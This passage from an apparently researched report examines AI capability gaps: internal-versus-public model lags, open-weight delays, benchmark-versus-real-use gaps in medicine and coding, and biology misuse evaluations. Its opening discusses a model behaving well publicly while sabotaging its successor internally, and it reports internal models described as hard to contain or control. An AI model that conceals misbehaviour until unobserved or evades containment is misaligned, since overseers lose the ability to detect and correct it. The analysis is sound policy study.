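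In the opposite and more worrying case, a model could answer the public's questions for 90 days without serious trouble and then misbehave inside the company, where it has other tools and permissions. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, warns that internal systems may be able to run commands without robust oversight. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say companies have often failed to put internal safeguards in place. A model that intended to sabotage its successor might behave well in public until it had the opportunity. A public release would therefore add evidence about a model, but the company would still have to test it in the setting where it will do research.

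Patel's point about monitoring is stronger than his general claim. If a company can't detect a customer designing a weapon, outsiders have little reason to believe it would detect thousands of agents tampering with training data. But the two jobs are different. A company monitoring a public service has to guess the intentions of strangers. When it monitors agents working internally, it can check full records of what the staff asked for, but the model may be trying to hide what it is doing.

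Release could also speed up AI research elsewhere, which *Beware delaying public deployment* considers plausibly the biggest drawback. Rivals could use the model in their own research or distill it by training their models on its answers. The refusals that Patel would allow might reduce this, but they would also leave the public with a less capable version. *Model access for third parties* lists safeguards as one cause of an access gap, along with delays and decisions not to release a model at all. A law would have to specify how similar the internal and public versions must be, or a company could comply by releasing a much weaker one. It would also need to limit the price, since a company could otherwise charge more than almost anyone can afford.

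*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a narrower release. A developer that used a model internally would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, and possibly to trusted outside evaluators. A model that was very good at AI research would then give its developer no special lead, so companies would have less reason to race to build one. Rivals' safety teams might also have found problems with the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The essay concedes that sharing would probably speed up AI progress at first by bringing lagging companies back into the race. For a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, a release to vetted researchers still seems much safer than 90 days of public use, because one successful attack would do irreversible harm.

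All of these rules need a way to catch companies that break them. A company could say that it was not using a new model for research while doing so on unmonitored chips. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to verify the reports.

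Once auditors could do that, a government could also limit the computing power directly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a waiting period with a cap on the share of computing power that a company may use to make its models more capable, and rate the cap about equal or slightly better. Political difficulties aside, they would use both, because the cap would slow progress immediately while the waiting period would have more effect in the long run.

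## How long the most advanced capabilities stay out of general reach

In the hospital example, a hacking capability became widely available eight months after it was demonstrated. Real capabilities spread in stages, so researchers estimate the access gap for each stage separately. The developer's staff usually have a model first, followed by paying customers, then anyone who can download an equivalent, and finally people with only a home computer. In 2026, most of these delays last months. The first delay is the hardest to measure because outsiders seldom see a company's internal models.

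### From the developer's staff to the public

The best outside evidence on internal models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, at least on well-defined tasks.

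Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval applies to one way of analysing the scores. Other ways gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

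Outsiders can't check the most important part of this assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, but it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems. Its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own account, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

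Including internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate.

Brinton used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. He estimated that the public models trailed by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's index, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its Fable model. For comparison, OpenAI's o1 and o3 were 6.5 points apart on the same index.

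We can convert points into time using the rate at which scores rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview model, gives Anthropic's estimate of the trend before Claude Opus 4.5 as 15.5 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 points takes about four months. At 1.9 times that rate, or 29.5 points a year, it takes about two months. Two months is the better estimate of the delay in 2026 because Brinton's comparison falls entirely within the faster period.

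This calculation requires both numbers to be on the same scale. Both come from Anthropic's version of the index, though Anthropic could have revised it between publishing the trend in April and METR's assessment. The public index from the research group Epoch AI uses a different scale, because Anthropic's version also includes internal benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's version, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's, but the 5-point difference doesn't show which model is more capable.

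The two-month estimate also covers only Anthropic. The chart dates an internal model from the day most employees could use it, so counting any earlier period when only a small team had access would make the delay longer.

As progress speeds up, widely available systems can be fewer months behind the most advanced ones but further behind in ability. The table shows how long it takes to gain 5 points at different rates of progress, and how many points a developer gains during a three-month delay.

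| Speed compared with the earlier trend | Points a year | Time to gain 5 points | Points gained in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.5 | 3.9 months | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 23.3 | 2.6 months | 5.8 |
| 1.9 | 29.5 | 2.0 months | 7.4 |
| 2.8 | 43.4 | 1.4 months | 10.9 |

The size of the gap in practice depends on what causes the delay. Some release work, such as negotiating with cloud providers, takes about the same number of weeks however fast research advances. If a release always took three months, the public would have been about 4 points behind at the old rate of progress and would be more than 7 points behind at the rate METR estimates. A developer could keep the gap at 5 points only by releasing its models faster and faster.

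### What early access does for researchers

A developer's staff use their early access to build the next model, which can widen the gap. Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's ability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the training method uses that power. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. For the overall pace of progress to double, the methods must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of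 the researchers' work, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much work. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's estimate is about 10 times as much work.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which fits this estimate. But in April, when staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than that. If that was right, a 12-fold gain is too small to double progress, and something other than AI assistance must account for much of the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Anthropic redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

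The answer matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. In a filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A model's test scores alone cannot show whether a company has reached the threshold, because that depends on what its staff achieve with the model.

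### From paid models to downloadable ones

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model is behind by finding when a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, first reached the same score. Using this method, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

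Broader comparisons give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap between open and closed models of 8 points, or about four months, on Epoch's public index. Mozilla, which favours open models, also estimated a lag of 4.4 months using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When closed models can do a 12-hour task, open ones can do a task of about seven hours.

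Developers' own estimates are in the same range. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 model in April, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

The delay is longer for hacking. On Epoch's separate index of cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's score matches that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should use this figure rather than the four-month average.

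Counting the roughly two months between internal use and public release, a developer has a hacking capability eight or nine months before anyone can download it. This is close to the eight months in the hospital example, but it assumes that Anthropic's internal delay is typical. Hospitals that learned of the capability only when the model went on sale would have six or seven months to prepare.

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what the tests cover. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, looked at the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. The gap on this index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't trust this forecast, despite the title. The average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed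 at just under five months over the same period, and much of the models' improvement had been in coding. Raschka still found a gap of 93 days on the forecast date.

The date of a comparison also affects the result. The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it suddenly drops. On 1 September, for example, Mozilla put the gap on Epoch's index at 5 points, compared with an average of 8. An estimate made just after a major open release will therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

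Comparisons over several years are harder still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to use a single set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. The best closed models may already be near the maximum score on an old test, so open models can catch up on it even if closed models are pulling further ahead on harder work.

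### Running a model at home

Few people who can download the largest open-weight models have the hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory. A top gaming chip has 32 gigabytes, so running the model would take 16 chips. Someone with one chip has to wait for a much smaller model that performs as well.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. That delay is much shorter than the couple of years in Toner's rule of thumb. But Epoch's estimate depends on benchmark scores, and a small model can match a large one on a benchmark while knowing less and making more mistakes elsewhere. The delay is therefore probably longer for difficult work. The 6 to 12 months already include the time open-weight models take to catch up, so adding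 them to the lags above would count that time twice.

The need for hardware is also a weak barrier to misuse, because people can pay a company to run an open model for them. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March. The delay before advanced capabilities reach home computers matters most for people who want to hide their use from providers or who lack a reliable internet connection.

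### The falling price of the same performance

A capability can also be on sale for some time before many people can afford it. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. Prices fall because chips improve, smaller models become more capable and companies compete for customers.

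At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the output from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost about $6.5 million. If the price fell ninefold each year, the same work would cost about $720,000 after one year and $80,000 after two. If it fell fiftyfold each year, the work would cost $130,000 after one year and $2,600 after two. Epoch's rates come from much easier questions, so they may not apply to a problem of this kind. But within two years, even the slower rate would bring the cost close to the $50,000 budget of the criminal group in the example test.

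Buyers who will accept slightly lower performance can save money straight away. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much.

### What moves the gap

Large developers have far more computing power than their customers to train and run models. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the companies use "like 10,000x more compute" with their models than the public does. This is a rough figure, not a measurement. For most of OpenAI's October results in mathematics, access to the model mattered more than the amount of computation.

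Developers who are behind can catch up by training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This saves them much of the work of figuring out how to produce good answers, though the copy may be weaker on problems their questions didn't cover. They need access to the stronger model, so a public release helps them start catching up, while a model kept inside the company is much harder to copy. The stronger model's developer can look for suspicious accounts, but a customer who is copying the model can look much like one who uses it heavily for ordinary work.

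Using more computation when running an open model can shorten its lag behind closed models, even without a new release. Suppose a closed model succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into a test network and an open one in 10%. If the attempts are independent, four attempts with the open model have a 34% chance of at least one success, slightly better than one attempt with the closed model. A lag measured with one attempt per task would therefore overstate how long an attacker who is willing to retry has to wait.

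A staged release lengthens the gap for the general public while shortening it for selected users, as Project Glasswing did for organisations that secure software. Governments could lengthen it for everyone by restricting releases, but in the United States they have mostly chosen not to. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it, and the testing programme that President Trump ordered in June is voluntary. Export controls on chips act more slowly, by making it harder for foreign developers to train models as good as the leading ones.

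### If the strongest models stay inside

The gap would grow most if companies stopped releasing their best models. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates described models far more powerful than anything on sale, which had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

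The sources were anonymous, and the report gives no measure of how much stronger the internal models are, so it is better evidence of disagreement inside the companies than of the size of the gap. But some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. Companies could sell products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, instead of general access to a model. Customers would benefit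 from some of the model's abilities, but outside researchers would find it harder to discover what else it could do.

A pause in releases would quickly widen the gap between internal and public models. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at 29.5 points a year and the company released nothing new for six months, a 5-point gap would grow to about 20 points, close to the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 on the same index. This assumes the faster pace continues. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

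Commercial pressure discourages such a pause, because companies need revenue to pay for computing power and can lose customers when a rival releases a model. This pressure may weaken if a company expects to gain more from using a model for its own research than from releasing it, so Patel wants to tie that use to public release.

A pause in releases would also make the usual comparisons misleading. Epoch, Mozilla and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models could keep improving and catch up with the best public closed models. The published lag would fall towards zero, even as the gap grew between the models available to the public and those used by the companies' own staff. To notice this, a regulator would need regular scores for internal models on a fixed set of tests,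 and the date when staff began using each model.

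## How much of a demonstrated ability survives in ordinary use

Customers who can buy a model may still get much less from it than its test scores suggest. This use gap varies widely. In some studies people with a model do no better than people without one, while some outsiders have got more from a model than its developer did. The causes of the gap include the user's skill, the money spent on each task, the scaffold, the model's reliability, the limits of the product, missing context and slow change inside organisations.

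### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the gap by testing the same models with and without users. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

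When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, and did no better than the control group. The score for identifying conditions fell by at least 60 percentage points when a person had to describe the symptoms and interpret the reply.

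Some participants left out important symptoms when talking to the model, and some didn't pick out a correct suggestion when it offered several. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with a language model playing the patients, but the results did not predict how real people would fail. A developer who tested a health product only on simulated patients could easily have missed the problem.

The models in this trial date from 2024, and someone who is ill may describe their symptoms more carefully than a volunteer reading a scenario. The figures are therefore weak evidence about current products. But few studies observe what people do with a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found 10 studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care, most of which relied on self-reports. In some experiments,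 people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, so even correct advice may go unused.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format affects how often consumer health AI appears to misjudge the urgency of a case. A regulator should therefore check that the questions in a test resemble the ones patients ask.

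Users with medical training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students, half of whom could use a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and the others 32.4%. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the right answer and none of the others did.

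Medical students know which details matter and can tell whether a suggestion is plausible, which probably explains much of the contrast with Bean's participants. But the two trials used different cases, so the difference between their results does not measure the value of medical training. Almost all the students had also used language models before. Skill matters for misuse too, so researchers have tested whether novices can act on a model's advice in a biology laboratory.

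### Microsoft's simulated cases

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how well a model can do when nobody has to describe their own symptoms to it. The study tested MAI-DxO, a scaffold that guides a language model through a diagnosis step by step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases. According to Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, general physicians with reference materials scored 36% and 47%.

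*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system started with only a short summary of each case, for example that a man in Argentina had a fever and failing lungs, and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", had the full case file and revealed a finding only when specifically asked for it.

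MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the fifth checks the work for errors. This arrangement raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of cases and ordered tests and doctor's visits costing an estimated $7,850 per case. The MAI-DxO scaffold, using the same model, solved 79.9% at $2,397 per case, which cut the cost by about 70% but added little accuracy. In a more expensive configuration, MAI-DxO solved 85.5% at $7,184 per case, so spending three times as much gained 5.6 points. A hospital might reasonably choose the cheaper version, and its patients would then get less than the system's best demonstrated performance. These costs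 are for medical care, but a buyer faces the same kind of choice when deciding how long to let a model work on a problem.

The comparison with doctors also depends on what the doctors are allowed to use. In the 2025 study, doctors with a median of 12 years' experience solved 20% of the cases without search engines or other references. Doctors perform well below their best without their usual books and colleagues, so a fair estimate of what AI adds should compare it with doctors' normal practice.

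The simulation leaves out much of what went wrong in Bean's trial. The gatekeeper never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, and it replies in clinical language. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, it makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems with only eight, so it seems to do this job well, but many real patients would give less useful answers.

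The journal cases also all involve patients whose illnesses were considered worth publishing. Hospitals see many people with minor complaints, and these cases can't show how often MAI-DxO would order unnecessary tests for such patients. The study did not establish whether using the system would help patients recover sooner or live longer. EconoTimes reports that a hospital study is planned. The most useful version would compare doctors who have the system with doctors who don't, since a hospital is unlikely to let the system work alone.

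### Information the model does not have

A model's answer depends heavily on how much information somebody has collected for it. In a study of emergency-room diagnosis, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers gave the model medical profiles and patient histories. In a hospital, somebody has to collect this information first, and the patient may be confused or unconscious.

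Models seem to do worse early in a medical case, when less is known. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes research by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who tested models at several stages of clinical reasoning. The models named the final diagnosis accurately but were much weaker at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain what a doctor knows so far. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order, so a model that does well with a complete file might never get the information it needs.

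*MentalHospital* (2026) tests this skill in psychiatry, where much of the information comes from talking to the patient. Twelve language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees took part in simulated consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model tested, and experts scored 37 points higher. The best models did better than the experts on diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment but worse on interviewing. A psychiatrist who interviews the patient and then consults a model might therefore do better than either alone, though the study did not test this.

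### Experienced programmers

Software is one of the fields where models score highest, yet the best-known trial of professional programmers found that AI slowed them down. METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects in early 2025. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, a difference of 39 percentage points (Dubach, 2026).

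This result comes from programmers who knew their code extremely well and were using early-2025 tools. They could often do a task faster than they could explain it to the tool and check its output. A programmer new to a project might have gained more from the same tools.

METR found another explanation when it compared automatic scoring with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two of the projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready for the project to use. Some of it lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, and some was hard to read. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix code that had passed, about a third of the time it would take to do the task by hand. A benchmark that checks only whether a program works would have counted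 the attempts that passed as complete successes.

Later measurements suggest that the slowdown has ended, but they don't show how large the gain is. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) calls these results very weak evidence for the size of the change, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

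Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no saving.

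METR also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some away. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to record how long each task took. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and is redesigning the study.

Better products may account for some of the improvement. During 2025, many developers adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files, run the program and correct their own mistakes. When the same model is used in a chat window, the user has to copy the code across, run it and report any errors. METR's trials can't separate the effects of better products and better models, because both changed between the two trials.

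Other evidence suggests larger gains but depends on more assumptions. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, respondents reported that AI had made them about three times as fast at the median but had increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value when AI saves time on work that matters little. The earlier trial also gives good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed.

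Epoch AI instead studied finished contributions to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It used three frontier models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours. These contributors have unusually good access to AI and know the tools well, so the result reflects what programmers can achieve more than what most do achieve.

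### Getting the right answer every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues gave models tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models could all do the tasks, scoring 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but they averaged only about 86% when they had to be right consistently.

The difference was much larger for other models. Across all 18, the score that allowed retries was 7.6 to 80.1 points higher than the score that required consistency. A company that chose a model by its best results could end up with a very unreliable product, especially if it picked a cheap one.

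The researchers deliberately selected for failures, keeping a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to a person. These figures therefore don't give the failure rate on ordinary requests. The test is better for finding where models are unreliable than for measuring how often a typical customer will notice a failure.

Vision was the weakest area, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses with 2,876 questions that people find easy, on skills ranging from reading text in an image to following a moving object. In Kelly's test, letting the model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. A firm that uses AI to read photographs of damaged cars, for example, may therefore be unable to fix the errors by paying for more computation. It would need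 a person to check the results, and the time spent checking would reduce what it gained from the model.

### From one task to a whole organisation

Saving time on one task may do little for an organisation if the rest of the work takes as long as before. Dubach says on his own website that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of software work. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing changes and getting them approved. If coding takes a share f of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job takes (1 − f) + f/s of the original time. If f is 30%, doubling the speed of coding reduces the total to 85% of the original time. Even if coding took no time, the total would be 70%.

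To gain more, a company has to change the other steps. It might let AI do part of the review, let small teams release software without committee approval, or drop meetings that were held to ration programmers' time. Some of these changes would create new risks, and managers may have good reasons to make them slowly.

Surveys from late 2026 are consistent with slow change. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

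The first two surveys measure adoption, which is a poor guide to ability. Gallup's 53% includes employees who used a chatbot only twice in a year for something as minor as finding a synonym. The Census figure is much lower partly because it counts each business once, whatever its size. A firm might also avoid a very capable model because of a privacy rule or an old computer system, or buy a mediocre one because its competitors did. Even enthusiastic daily use doesn't prove that a model is good at the job, since the developers in METR's first trial believed a tool was helping them when it was slowing them down.

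Profit is closer to what companies care about, but it doesn't measure ability either. If every firm in a market uses the same model to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and none will report higher profits.

### When outsiders get more than the developer did

The use gap can also reverse, with users getting more from a model than was shown before its release, because outsiders keep experimenting with it. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways users can add to a model's abilities without training a new one. Users can spend more computation on each answer, as when DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3; build a better system around the model, as with Big Sleep; or combine it with information or equipment the developer lacked.

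Outside groups, some with few resources, have also built their own systems for finding software flaws. A hacking agent might need both a good scaffold to recognise a flaw and a lot of computation to search enough code to find one, so testing each separately could underestimate what the agent can do.

Specialised data may produce the largest gains, but outsiders can rarely observe them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training computation would. If a government added classified data to a model, the developer might never learn what the resulting model could do.

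Most products built on a model don't extend its abilities in any important way. A language-learning app or a customer-service agent usually does less than the model could. A regulator therefore doesn't need to examine every product for dangerous new abilities, but it has to find the few that matter among a very large number. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public benchmark results and sites where programmers share code. This would help find published scaffolds, but not those that criminals or governments keep secret.

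Large numbers of agents can also produce effects that tests of a single model would miss. If many financial firms use agents built on the same model, one flaw could make all the agents sell at once, and each sale could trigger others. Future models that keep learning after release could also acquire abilities or lose their safety training after the developer has tested them. Current models mostly don't learn this way, since learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

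These gains weaken laws that rely on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would normally need 10^26 training operations but needs only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts, reasons for longer or runs as several copies working together. The smaller figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk, so the presumption would not apply, though the user would pay more for each answer.

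Regulators could instead monitor or restrict how people run models. Ansari examines 20 ways of doing so and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. But most depend on the provider cooperating, and none would be adequate against a state running the model itself. Since users can also train away an open-weight model's safeguards, rules about use would work best for paid services.

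### Which causes will shrink

Better models should reduce the losses that occur when users describe a problem badly. A model can ask about a missing symptom, explain why it matters and state its main recommendation clearly. This would probably have helped many of Bean's participants, but it would be less help to a patient who distrusts the answer or can't get to a hospital.

Simple scaffolds should also matter less as developers train models to plan, use tools and check their own work. The average gain from MAI-DxO, 11 points, was larger than the gain for o3, which suggests that the scaffold helped weaker models more. But Goemans and colleagues expect some complex scaffolds to become more useful as models improve, because a capable model can make better use of many tools or coordinate with other agents. The average user could then get closer to a model's tested ability while the most skilled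 users moved further beyond it.

Falling prices will close the spending gap for any fixed task, but not at the frontier, where a company may spend millions of dollars on one problem while a subscriber still expects an answer for a few cents. Reliability should improve too, but Rabanser and colleagues found that it was improving slowly, so it may not keep pace with peak ability. For tasks that involve pictures, models will probably need better vision as well as longer reasoning.

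Product limits depend partly on decisions that have little to do with a model's ability. A developer may add stricter safeguards to a more capable model, which would widen the gap between what the model can do and what legitimate users in fields such as security research can do with it. The context a model receives also depends on factors other than its ability. A stronger model could make better use of a patient's records, but only if the hospital has accurate records and the law allows the model to read them.

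Slow organisational change is the cause least likely to disappear when a better model arrives. Agents may do some of the work of connecting software and rewriting procedures, but managers still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and regulators and staff may have to agree. Even so, this gap can close quickly in some places. If a hospital's software already has access to its records and the supplier replaces the model inside it with a better one, staff could have a much more capable system the next morning without adopting anything new.

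## Whether misuse follows the demonstration or the practice

Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so misuse depends on whether they can use the abilities a model shows in tests to do harm. Researchers have studied this most closely for biological weapons and hacking. The best models do extremely well on tests in both fields, but making a pathogen requires laboratory work, while a hacker can do almost everything on a computer.

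### Test questions and written plans in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists helped write the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam answered 52% of them correctly, while human experts scored 21.1%. On a second test, about laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 models compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, while experts scored 31%. Beam tied for third place on the first test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, from DeepSeek's open-weight V4 family, so a model that scored well above the experts is already available to download.

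The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar results with its own questions. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts scored 44% on biology troubleshooting and the best models scored almost twice that.

These tests measure how well a model answers when the question comes from an expert, who has already noticed what went wrong and described it in the right terms. A novice, like the participants in Bean's medical trial, may not know which details to mention. A novice may also fail to recognise a bad answer.

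AISI came closer to real use by asking people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a difficult virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval: 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 54% of the group using models would have done so.

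This is good evidence that novices can get useful written instructions from a model. AISI also checked selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found that they could work. But the study didn't test whether the novices could carry out their own protocols, which takes skills that writing them does not.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

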